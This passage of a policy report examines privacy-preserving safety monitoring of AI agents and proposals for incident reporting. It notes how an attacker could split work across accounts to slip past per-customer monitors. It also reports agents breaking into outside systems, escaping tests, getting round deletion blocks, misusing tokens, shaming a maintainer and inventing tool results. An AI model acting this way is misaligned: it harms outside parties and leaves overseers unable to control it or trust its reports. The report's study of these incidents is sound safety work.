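| What reads the content | Automated safety systems, run by Anthropic or on some platforms by the cloud company | Automated safety systems |
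| What the customer receives | A "Safety Case" without prompts or responses | The full alert |
| What the provider's staff learn | No content under fully automated review; Anthropic's announcement leaves open whether they see categories or counts | The alert's category and severity, but no content |

Suppose the clinic-software company uses EFS directly through Anthropic. The coding agent still sends its requests to Anthropic's model, so Anthropic's servers process the code, the error message and the token. The prompts and outputs then go to the company's cloud storage as what Anthropic calls "Sealed Safety Data". According to Pogorelec, Anthropic keeps no copy after the transfer and does not use the data to train models or classifiers.

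Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic. Anthropic says these systems look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. If they detect a potential threat, they create a Safety Case. The company's security team can collect it from its storage or through an API, and can also send it to the software that gathers alerts from its other systems.

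A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so it can pass through those systems without exposing patients' names. But an analyst who wants to know why the agent used the token has to find the session itself. Stripe, the payments company, expects its own security controls to govern access to and review of its stored conversation logs.

Holding the encryption keys gives the customer only limited control. The monitoring system cannot look for patterns in text it cannot decrypt, so the customer has to let it use the keys. The customer could presumably withdraw that permission, but might then lose access to the models that require monitoring.

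The customer also has to trust that the monitoring software does not copy what it reads. Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that technical guarantees can be stronger than policy alone. One option is confidential computing, in which hardware isolates data from the people who operate the machine. Another is remote attestation, in which a machine provides cryptographic evidence of the software it is running. Tetali also lists unsolved difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because evidence about one version of the software does not cover the next, and a provider will want to update its detectors often. OpenAI did not specify in its preview whether Private Safety Processing uses these techniques, and Anthropic did not mention them when it announced EFS.

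EFS customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. A company that chooses only its own storage has presumably not ruled out review by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but a customer that uses its own storage pays its cloud provider for the space and for every read, write and transfer.

According to Anthropic, its service for hosting agents does not run sessions under EFS, and its batch service refuses new jobs. Other features that agents use may keep working under their ordinary retention rules. For example, if an engineer gives an agent Anthropic's code execution tool, Anthropic can keep data from that tool for up to 30 days. Customers cannot rely on the API to block such a request, so they have to check which features their agents use.

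Anthropic also warns, under the heading "Retention regardless of arrangement", that it may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, even with ZDR. It does not explain there how this applies to EFS, which is supposed to leave no copy with Anthropic, so a customer would want to settle this in its contract. OpenAI's exception is narrower and clearer. It keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because US law requires it to report apparent cases.

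### When a cloud company runs the checks

On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company operates EFS and the data stays within its environment. AWS had moved away from the June arrangement before the beta. It now calls the setting that allowed sharing with model providers "legacy" and says it does not share customers' content with them. AWS staff may instead review flagged traffic from Fable 5 and 5.1, because Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access.

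According to a version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* from before the November beta, customers eligible for EFS would have ZDR through December 31, 2026. After that, AWS would retain all their traffic on these models for up to 30 days, and it planned to let them use their own storage and encryption keys.

For a customer that already trusts AWS with its data, this solves much of the problem Farris described. But someone could plan an intrusion through Bedrock and carry it out through Anthropic's own API, leaving each company with only part of the evidence. AWS rules out giving the content to Anthropic but does not say whether it passes on alerts. Neither company would see requests the attacker sent to an OpenAI model or to an open-weight model on a private server.

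For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS retains only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, whereas for Fable 5 and 5.1 it retains everything. If the multi-session argument is right, keeping only flagged traffic is a weak safeguard, because the requests in a split attack may all look harmless to the classifier. Private Safety Processing is meant to address this weakness in OpenAI's existing checks, but OpenAI did not say in its preview whether the system would run on Bedrock.

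### One customer's sessions or everyone's

When Anthropic announced EFS, it said that effective detection requires correlating data "across time and accounts". It did not say whether it meant one customer's accounts or those of many customers. EFS stores each customer's content separately, so comparing content across customers would take an extra step that neither the announcement nor the API documentation describes. OpenAI refers to "related interactions" and to bad actors who coordinate across accounts, but does not define what makes interactions related.

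After a breach like the one at Braintrust, a thief could use the keys of ten companies to run a tenth of an attack through each, leaving only a few odd requests in every company's records. Software could compare limited details between customers, such as the address of the server under attack, without moving whole conversations. But even an address can reveal what a customer is working on, so a bank that had agreed to automated checks of its own logs might still object to having details from them compared with other customers' data.

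The gap may be fairly small for deliberate attackers. Anthropic still stores conversations from consumer accounts, and by default it stores business traffic on its most capable models. A criminal who opens a new account probably won't qualify for EFS. The remaining risk comes mostly from stolen keys, insiders at eligible companies and the customers of products built on Claude. If so, EFS gives up less security than Anthropic implied in June.

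The gap is larger for agent failures because they don't depend on bad intent. A reputable hospital's agent can mistake a live database for a test copy as easily as anyone else's. Banks, hospitals and law firms have the strongest reasons to adopt EFS, and agent failures at these institutions can do serious harm. If the software monitors each company separately, forty similar failures at forty companies could each look like a local problem.

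### Alerts and failure rates

As the two companies describe them, these systems look for serious risks and do not measure how often agents fail. According to Pogorelec, EFS can also help identify agents that act beyond their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a software vulnerability to get into an internal database, so the agent that used a colleague's token might trigger a Safety Case. If it had permission to delete databases and only typed the wrong name, the clinics would lose the same appointments, but a misuse detector would find little. A session in which the engineer noticed the wrong name and stopped the agent would be even less likely to be flagged.

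Providers already know from their billing records how much their models are used, but they lack the reliable count of failures needed to calculate a failure rate. Suppose OpenAI receives 200 alerts of one category from a million sessions, or 20 per 100,000. Customers investigate and find that only 20 of the alerts were real failures, so the confirmed rate is 2 per 100,000. OpenAI would learn this only if the customers reported their findings, and it leaves that decision to them.

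Neither figure includes failures that the software missed. To estimate those, somebody has to read a random sample of sessions without alerts, but these systems are designed to keep the provider's staff from reading such sessions. Customers could read the samples themselves and report the totals, but neither company asked for this when it presented its system.

Anthropic's promise not to train on the data also means that if a detector misses a new kind of failure at a bank, Anthropic cannot use that bank's logs to train a better one. If it heard about the failure from somebody else, it could still write a new rule and have its software search the stored traffic. But Anthropic does not specify in the EFS announcement how long traffic is stored or whether it will search older traffic in this way. If the records were on Anthropic's own servers, its authorised staff could investigate flagged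 sessions directly, subject to its access rules.

Regulators, researchers and other deployers gain even less. When presenting their systems, neither company committed to publishing the number of alerts, their categories or the share that customers confirmed. Publishing these totals need not expose anyone's logs. Differential privacy, which mathematically limits what a published figure can reveal about any one contributor, could protect small groups of customers. For now, a hospital that adopts EFS gets better warnings about its own agents, but outsiders learn little more than they would if the hospital kept all its logs local.

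### What a customer has to do about an alert

With EFS, flags go directly to the customer and "their people take it from there", as Anthropic puts it. Neither the announcement nor the API documentation sets a deadline for investigating an alert or requires the customer to tell Anthropic, a regulator or anyone affected what it found. Contracts may add such duties, and the customer may have legal duties separate from EFS.

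AWS is more demanding, and may ask a customer for information about its use of Bedrock if abuse detection identifies a potential violation. If the customer does not respond, AWS may suspend its access to a model or to all of Bedrock. The request goes to the email address on the AWS account, so a company that never checks that mailbox could lose its agents without knowing why. The threat of suspension gives customers a reason to answer, but the procedure concerns breaches of terms and policies, and the accidental deletion of a database may not be a breach.

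An alert that goes only to the customer is also a poor safeguard if the customer is responsible for the misuse. The employee who receives a Safety Case might be the one misusing the model, or the company might approve of what the agent is doing. OpenAI would still see the category and severity and could act. Anthropic said that its enforcement systems still applied to all traffic during the temporary ZDR arrangement, but when it announced EFS, it did not say whether a Safety Case could itself lead to enforcement. OpenAI's design therefore gives the provider a clearer role when a customer cannot be trusted, but it also lets the provider judge customers on very little information.

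In an accident like the deleted database, the company would probably discover the loss before it opened any alert, though a Safety Case might still help it find the cause. Another company running the same agent, with an equally powerful token in an old file, would get no warning from that Safety Case unless the first company or the provider passed one on.

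## The case for reporting agent incidents to a public or shared body

Supporters of incident reporting want companies to report agent failures to a body other than the deployer or the model provider. That body would investigate serious cases and warn everyone else. Most proposals ask companies to preserve their logs and explain what happened, but not to hand over every session.

The events of July 2026 show why proponents want agent incidents reported. On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform for open-weight models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI did not reveal until five days later that its own models had done it during an internal test (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Other developers then found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before, according to *Incident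 Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). These developers presumably had much of the evidence already, and OpenAI's announcement gave them a reason to look for it. A report can also give deployers a reason to check their own systems. For example, a company that read about the PocketOS deletion could have searched its own projects for old tokens the same day.

### Who would report what, and to whom

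In September 2026, the AI policy think tank GovAI published Zaheed Kara's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which makes seven recommendations. Kara wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases. To help them, lawmakers would specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source. Governments would test safe harbours, which shield companies that report early and candidly from some legal consequences. Developers would have to plan fixes, their follow-through would be checked, and the lessons would be shared with the whole industry.

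With better tracing, Hugging Face might have learned sooner whose agent had attacked it. The preservation rule is harder to apply to customers' use, because a provider can't preserve data it has promised not to store for zero-data-retention customers. Lawmakers would have to override such contracts, exempt them or make the customer keep the records. Kara's recommendations also apply mainly to frontier developers, so a regulator might never hear about a deletion at a clinic-software company unless the model provider found out.

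In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Lee Dixon and Frase (2024) propose combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting to an independent body, such as a government agency or professional association. This would give more people a way to report. If a company's agent deleted a database of clinic appointments and the mandatory rules didn't cover the incident, the company could still report it voluntarily. If the company didn't report it, a clinic that had lost its appointments could do so as a citizen.

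Under Lee Dixon and Frase's plan, one authority would set minimum requirements to keep reports from hospitals and banks comparable, and agencies would adapt those requirements to their own sectors. A separate agency would investigate the root causes of significant incidents. Lee Dixon and Frase also recommend exploring automated collection of technical data, the part of their plan closest to pooling logs.

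The most detailed scheme for deployers comes from an industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance. In August 2026 it published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential channel for reporting AI security incidents and near misses. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. Under the draft, deployers, AI developers, cloud and tool providers, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure could take part, and governments could observe but would have no control.

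Suppose a member's agent found a credential and used it to enter a supplier's system. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes what the member would then have to do.

1. Preserve the evidence, including prompts, agent traces, tool calls, permissions and credentials.
2. Notify the supplier as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive adds that customers would have to hear of a credible data exposure within 72 hours.
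3. Send SAFE a confidential initial report within four business days.
4. Publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where appropriate.
5. Provide an update on its fixes within 90 days.

The member would have to report the incident whatever the agent's intent, even if the agent had mistaken the supplier's system for a simulation. SAFE would compare reports, look for recurring failures and recommend controls.

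The deleted database in the invented case might not qualify, though, because the agent damaged its own operator's data and leaked nothing. Besides certain near misses, Axios lists unauthorised access to a third party's system, breaches of confidential information, and continued probing of a live target after the operator suspects that the agent lacks authorisation. SiliconANGLE describes the channel as open to "agent misbehavior" more generally, so the company could probably submit the case anyway, but the duties and deadlines seem designed for intrusions. Deadlines also don't help until someone notices a problem. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July, which Anthropic detected only in late September.

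SAFE was still a proposal in September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed it as a current request for comments. On September 14, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that the alliance had joined the foundation. The alliance's members include large deployers such as Visa, BlackRock and Capital One. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the alliance when the draft came out, so the exchange would have lacked the two companies whose models had just attacked outsiders.

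In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN development official, objects that participating organisations would run the exchange and no public, non-commercial body would hold the reports. Accascina wants reports to stay confidential and lessons to be public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. Otherwise, a company might cite safety to withhold a report that is only embarrassing. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) promises neutral governance in which no vendor controls the findings. This addresses the concern that one company could dominate, but not the concern that the industry would be judging itself.

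The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already runs a narrower information-sharing arrangement. Its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, and the forum has piloted sharing among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists what members may share: exploitable flaws such as jailbreaks, threats to the models themselves, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to improve their evaluations or detect attacks.

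The forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at its members, but it gives no examples and doesn't say how many items they shared. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had earlier described the details of its implementation and use as unclear. A bank or hospital that only deploys agents is not part of the pilot.

| Proposal | Who reports | What they report | Who receives it | What others learn |
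|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Frontier AI developers, by law | Incidents and near misses, including internal ones | Government authorities | Lessons from investigations |
| Lee Dixon and Frase | Organisations under mandatory rules; anyone else by choice | Specified incidents, plus what volunteers and the public notice | An independent outside body | Root causes and trends |
| SAFE (draft) | Members, including deployers | Unauthorised access, breaches of confidential information, certain near misses | The exchange and affected organisations | A preliminary report where appropriate; recommended controls |
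| Frontier Model Forum | Six large developers, voluntarily | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | The other members | General progress updates |

Kara would require developers to report near misses, while the forum would leave most of them to voluntary channels. The forum argues that companies will share less if joining a discussion can trigger a legal duty to report. It speaks for companies that would bear that duty, but the concern is reasonable.

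Without a reporting body, outsiders are also least likely to hear about near misses. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Muncaster's (2026) *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes a story about an agent that probed a boundary and failed. Voluntary channels may work for companies that already want to share, but they let a company with an embarrassing pattern of near misses stay silent.

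### Open-weight models and the supply chain

Matias and Zhang argue that reporting duties for developers miss a growing part of the problem. Developers cannot see how others use their open-weight models, so if an agent running on one deletes a database, a law that requires only developers to report will produce no report. New York's and California's laws place the duty only on developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

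Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from across the deployment supply chain. In the deleted database case, the deployer would have the log, and the database host would have a record of the deletion. The makers of the agent software might have heard similar complaints from other users, and the clinics would know that their appointments had vanished. A shared body could combine these accounts even though the model's developer knew nothing. It would need a common way to identify the model, because the deployer may have modified or renamed it.

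Matias and Zhang also criticise laws that cover models based on the computing power used to train them. They would consider an agent's autonomy, where it works and what tools it can use. By those criteria, a small model with an access token for a live medical system deserves more attention than a large one that drafts marketing emails. These criteria would bring many more organisations under the rules, including small ones with no compliance staff. Matias and Zhang recommend infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, partly because they think New York's law gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting.

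They treat a June 2026 demonstration at the University of Toronto as more concerning than the Hugging Face breach. Researchers there showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Supply-chain reporting would help less against such a worm than against accidents, since whoever released it would probably not report it. Victims could still report attacks, and their reports might reveal that separate attacks came from the same worm.

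### What outsiders can learn without the logs

Researchers have tried to study agent failures from public material, with some success. By 2024, the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports of harm from AI, some of them about the same event. It relies heavily on news reports, and journalists favour stories that are novel, emotional or obviously harmful, so it under-represents technical failures with modest consequences. The PocketOS deletion was startlingly fast, and the company's founder was willing to talk about it. If there had been a backup from the same morning, the deletion probably would not have made the news.

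Many incident lists mix attacks that hurt someone with researchers' demonstrations, so their totals mean little. The security company Enkrypt AI tries to avoid this in its *Agent Incident Registry*, which sorts events into real-world attacks and misuse, safety failures without an attacker, disclosed vulnerabilities and research demonstrations. A separate field shows whether a real party suffered harm, so a near miss can appear as a safety failure without inflating the count of harmful events. Each event also gets one permanent number, a source that the company has retrieved and a verbatim quotation from it.

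This makes the registry useful to a security team asking whether something has happened before. But Enkrypt AI warns that the registry offers no "deployment base rates" and that its counts depend on who publishes. Counts in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* also depend on who publishes. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has catalogued 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 21 come from documents that Anthropic published about its own models and only 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's higher count reflects how much it disclosed and is almost no evidence of whose models misbehave more often. Another 18 incidents come from METR's own evaluations, and companies shared the last 2 anonymously. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

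The most ambitious attempt to avoid this dependence on companies and journalists is *Scheming in the wild*, a paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for posts in which people shared screenshots or links showing AI systems misbehaving. They were looking for "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers want, and for related behaviour such as a single action against a user's wishes. Many of their cases are therefore more like the deleted database than like scheming.

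Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched for posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 and found 3,391,950. A cheap language model discarded almost 95% of these as irrelevant, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 read the remaining posts and screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9, with instructions to assume a mundane error when in doubt. 895 posts scored 5 or more. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

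To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and the model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. Still, 516 of the 698 incidents received only a 5, a score that allows for partial evidence, minor misbehaviour or doubts about credibility. None scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that case, an agent published a blog post shaming a volunteer maintainer of the Python library matplotlib who had rejected its code. In a case closer to the invented one, an agent blocked from deleting files found another way to delete them.

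These examples are valuable because they show that behaviour familiar from laboratory tests also occurs in ordinary use. The AI Incident Database, an older source, had only a small fraction of them. But screenshots can be fake, and X attracts people who work in technology. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that confidentiality may prevent developers inside companies from sharing transcripts. So this method probably provides the least information about the banks, hospitals and law firms that have the best reasons to keep their logs local.

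The UK government's AI Security Institute, which also funded that study, has counted tools instead of failures. Its paper *How are AI Agents used?* analyses 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the dominant open standard for connecting agents to outside systems. They were public on sites such as GitHub, so the institute didn't need access to anyone's logs.

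Working with the Bank of England, the institute found that tools which act on other systems, such as by editing files or controlling a browser, grew from about a quarter of monthly downloads to 65% over 16 months. Software development and other IT work accounted for 90% of all downloads. Servers that can make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. A financial regulator could use these figures to decide where to look for trouble. However, they would not include private tools that a bank writes for its own agents, and the download data may underrepresent regions that rely less on the Python Package Index.

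The security company Island scanned 33,563 builds of MCP servers for defects and found something to review in nearly half of them, according to *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers* (Mitchell, 2026). Island did not classify these findings as confirmed vulnerabilities or incidents.

### Why these counts are not failure rates

Calculating a failure rate requires a denominator, such as the number of sessions in which the agent could have failed, and public reports don't include one. Outsiders see only the number of reports, which is roughly the number of sessions, times the share of sessions that fail, times the share of failures that somebody notices and publishes.

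Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month of their study and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. If the use of agents had tripled over that period and users had become 60% more likely to post about a failure, the count would have risen 4.8-fold even with agents failing at the same rate. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so a general increase in talk about AI misbehaviour does not explain the whole rise. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that this does not rule out heavier use of agents or better evidence in the posts. Several more capable agents also came out during those months.

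Dividing the number of posts on X by the AI Security Institute's figures for tool downloads, which rose from 80,000 to 14 million in about a year, would produce a rate with no clear meaning, because downloads don't measure use. Someone may download a tool once and use it ten thousand times, or never run it, and automated software builds can fetch the same tool repeatedly.

News coverage also distorts incident counts. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single entry in the organisation's incident monitor, about the study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues. That entry covers nearly 700 cases, while another may cover one deleted database, so the number of entries reflects how many stories the monitor picked up rather than how many incidents occurred.

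Even better public databases would not show how often agent sessions lead to incidents, because only the deployer and the provider know how many sessions ended without trouble. A shared body could work out that rate only if companies reported how much they used their agents as well as their incidents.

### Reports as evidence in lawsuits

A candid incident report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that such a report is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. If the clinic-software company reported that a colleague's token had been sitting in a readable file for months, the clinics' lawyers would want the report as evidence.

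Kara's pilot safe harbours are one reply. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* similarly proposes protecting developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. For voluntary schemes, it suggests that developers pay a deposit on joining and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith. A company would then risk losing money by staying silent, though a large developer might forgo the deposit if an incident were embarrassing enough.

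Whether the clinics could get compensation depends on what the law protects. If it only stopped them from using the report in court, they could still sue over their lost appointments and demand the agent's log. If it also shielded the company from liability for the deletion, they might get nothing. Lawmakers will probably find the narrower version easier to accept. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores doubted that they would offer AI companies immunity after a summer of agents escaping from tests, and asked what SAFE could offer instead. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record.

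SAFE promises confidentiality, but Axios reports that it has no formal safe harbour. A court order may override a private body's promise, as one did OpenAI's promise to delete chats. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. But Nvidia helped write the draft, and companies' willingness to share before the first lawsuit is weak evidence of what they will do after it.

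### Details that could help attackers

Publishing an incident can also show attackers how to repeat it. The security company Rapid7 (2022) made this argument about a US rule requiring public disclosure of serious cyber incidents within four business days. If the affected company has not yet contained the problem, copycats can do more damage, and other companies with the same weakness become targets.

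SAFE's draft partly avoids this by keeping the four-day report confidential and making publication subject to security, legal and investigative limits. In ordinary software, a company can usually wait for a patch before publishing. Krell notes that agent failures often have no patch, because the behaviour varies from run to run. Waiting for a fix could therefore delay publication indefinitely.

The risk also depends on the kind of failure. Attackers can copy a working prompt injection, so a shared body should be careful with the text. Details of the deleted database would help them much less. The lesson from that incident is that companies should look for old tokens with excessive permissions, and deployers can do this without waiting for anyone to change the model.

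Secrecy also does harm when reporting channels work badly. Many people who discover a jailbreak post it on social media, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Someone who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to report it to each company separately. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends a standard report form, legal protection for good-faith researchers and a central organisation that sorts reports and coordinates the response. Such an organisation could give the affected companies the details before the public sees them.

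### Different definitions and too many reports

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) states that no agreed definition of an AI incident existed as of July 2025. The paper's working definition includes near misses, whereas the OECD's requires harm. One company might therefore report ten incidents and another only two, even if both had the same ten events. The Frontier Model Forum warns that vague definitions lead to this kind of inconsistency.

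Lee Dixon and Frase propose an official classification system, with a standard set of facts that every report includes and room for each sector's own needs. If a common form recorded separately whether the agent broke a limit, whether anyone suffered harm and whether an attacker was involved, each user could count the events that fit their own definition of an incident, without everyone having to agree on one. Enkrypt AI's registry already records some of these facts separately.

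The forum also worries that broad definitions would make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones. Suppose a country's deployers run 50 million agent sessions a month and one in 10,000 contains a near miss. That would produce 5,000 reports a month, which about 30 analysts could read at an hour each. If companies also had to report every command that failed for lack of permission, there might be a hundred times as many reports, and the body would need about 3,000 analysts.

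Software could do much of the sorting, as it did for the posts on X, but it would miss some serious cases, so the body would have to check samples of what it discarded. It would be simpler to ask companies for full reports only on serious incidents and revealing near misses, and for monthly totals of everything else. A company that reported 12 blocked deletions in 400,000 sessions, or 3 per 100,000, would expose none of its prompts and would supply the total number of sessions, which the public databases lack.

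## What one organisation's logs cannot show

Keeping logs local does little harm when a failure is common, because each deployer will soon see it for itself. The harm grows as failures become rarer, because most deployers then see none and can't tell whether they were safe or just lucky.

### The chance of seeing a rare failure

If every task has the same chance p of ending in a particular failure, and tasks don't affect each other, then n tasks all avoid the failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. The same formula applies to repeated jailbreak attempts.

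Suppose an agent deletes the wrong database once in every 50,000 tasks. A deployer that runs 10,000 tasks a year has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one such deletion in a year. It would need about 150,000 tasks, or 15 years, for a 95% chance, and the model would have changed many times by then.

The 82% of deployers that see no deletion can't conclude that the agent never deletes the wrong database. They can only put an upper bound on the rate. The usual bound is the rate p at which n tasks would all go well 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 10,000 clean tasks, this "rule of three" gives an upper bound of about 1 in 3,300, which is 15 times the true rate in the example.

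*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons. It showed that they could learn little from published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major blood-vessel injury. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

The n in the formula counts only tasks that somebody checked. If the deployer reads a random sample of 500 logs and finds no deletions, its upper bound is about 1 in 170, however many tasks the agent ran. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a search service that likewise returns an upper bound, as well as an estimate of zero, when a sample of records contains no match.

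A cautious upper bound can also lead to bad decisions. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn of this in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* and argue that outside information is especially valuable when one's own count is zero. A deployer that planned for three deletions a year might ban a useful agent over a failure it should expect once in five years. Other companies' figures would correct the mistake, so deployers can benefit from pooling too.

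### What 200 deployers could learn together

Suppose that 200 such deployers combine their figures. Together they run 2 million tasks a year and would have about 40 deletions on average. About 36 of the deployers would see at least one deletion. From its own logs, a deployer with exactly one would estimate the rate at 1 in 10,000, which is five times too high. The other 164 or so would estimate it at zero.

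Pooling reports only from companies that had deletions would not fix this. If the 36 companies reported their deletions and task totals while the others reported nothing, the pool would show 40 deletions in about 360,000 tasks, or 1 in 9,000. Calculating the true rate also requires the task totals of companies that had no deletions.

If a model update then doubled the failure rate, the pool would record about 80 deletions the following year instead of about 40. Random variation around 40 is typically about 6, its square root, and the chance of reaching 80 by luck is less than one in a million. Each deployer's expected number of deletions would rise only from 0.2 to 0.4. More than half of the deployers would have no deletions in either year, and one that had its first deletion after the update couldn't tell whether the update caused it.

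Failure rates do change this much between real models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations for several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, cases in which the model misstated or invented tool results rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 responses. Someone who checked 10,000 responses from each model would expect about 6 cases from the first and 21 from the second, and could probably notice the increase without anyone else's logs. But responses supporting extremism rose from about 1 to 5 per 100,000, and the same person would probably see none from either model. These measurements exclude ChatGPT Enterprise, API and Codex traffic, so they reveal little about the agents that businesses run.

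Failures that nobody has thought of are harder to find, because a reviewer may need several examples to recognise a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that they would reliably notice a new type of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times in their audit, and they allowed for up to ten new types. On those assumptions, about 700,000 conversations were enough to rule out new types more common than roughly 1 in 35,000 conversations. By the same standard, a deployer with 10,000 tasks could rule out only types more common than 1 in 500 tasks.

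New types of failure also keep appearing after many sessions have been examined. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) studied 5,001 real sessions with coding agents and sorted the failures into 538 categories. They then drew sessions at random and tracked the chance that the next one would contain a failure from a category they had not yet seen. That chance started at about 15% and fell slowly to below 10%. On average, their method needed 3,045 sessions to establish with 95% confidence that it was below 10%.

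An attack on many companies can also be invisible to each of them. Suppose the software at each of 200 companies blocks an average of one suspicious instruction a month, and an attacker then tries the same trick once at each company. A company that blocks two instructions that month has no reason for alarm, since it would block two or more by chance in about a quarter of months. The pooled count, however, would rise from about 200 to about 400.

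Near misses are more common than losses, so a deployer is more likely to see them, but it may not realise that they keep happening elsewhere. If agents stop at a confirmation prompt ten times for every database they delete, each deployer would see about two near misses a year, and its engineers might dismiss both as quirks of a particular project. The pooled logs would contain about 400, enough to identify the kinds of task or tool they have in common.

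Even the pool of 2 million tasks would have only an 18% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million tasks, the same chance that a single deployer has of seeing the database deletion. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if more than a billion people run agents continuously, a one-in-a-billion failure could still happen many times.

### Crash reports from a billion computers

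Microsoft has tested the value of pooling with crash reports from ordinary software. Its Windows Error Reporting service began in 1999, and a decade later about a billion computers could send it reports, according to *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009). When a program crashes, the computer creates a short label from the program's name, the component that failed and the location of the failure in the code. If the user agrees, the computer sends the label to Microsoft, which groups reports with the same label into a "bucket".

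More than 90% of reports end there. If programmers need more data, the service requests a small extract of memory, and occasionally the full memory or log files, from computers that later hit the same fault.

One user's records would have been little use for finding rare bugs. In a trial of a Microsoft program with 3.6 million users, fewer than 0.18% had two or more failures in 30 days. By pooling reports, Microsoft isolated bugs that had been in Windows NT and Office for over five years and were too rare to reproduce in a laboratory. Before releasing Windows Vista, Microsoft's programmers fixed 5,000 bugs that they had found through pooled reports from test versions, after fixing more than 100,000 with automated code-checking tools.

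Pooling also revealed causes that no single report could show. When crashes appeared to come from a part of Windows, Microsoft found that 96% of the affected computers were running one outside company's driver, far more than the share of all computers running it. The driver's maker then found the bug in its code. In another case, a processor manufacturer had already documented a fault but did not know how often it occurred until Microsoft showed it the reports. Two days after the manufacturer released a fix, reports had dropped to 20% of their peak.

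Glerum and colleagues helped build the service, so they had reason to present it favourably. They found that programmers were 4.5 to 5.1 times as likely to fix a bug from an automatic report as one reported by a person, but part of that advantage comes from the technical detail in automatic reports. Finding the most common bugs did not require pooling on this scale. Microsoft used reports from 9,000 of its own staff to fix, in three weeks, the bugs behind more than 22% of the error reports from a test version of Office. A large bank could probably find its agents' most frequent failures in the same way. It would miss more of the rare ones, which were numerous in Microsoft's data. The least common quarter of reports filled around 90% of the buckets.

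A company's administrators could send its reports to a private server and then pass all, some or none of them on to Microsoft. The label was the least sensitive part of a report and the part Microsoft needed most often.

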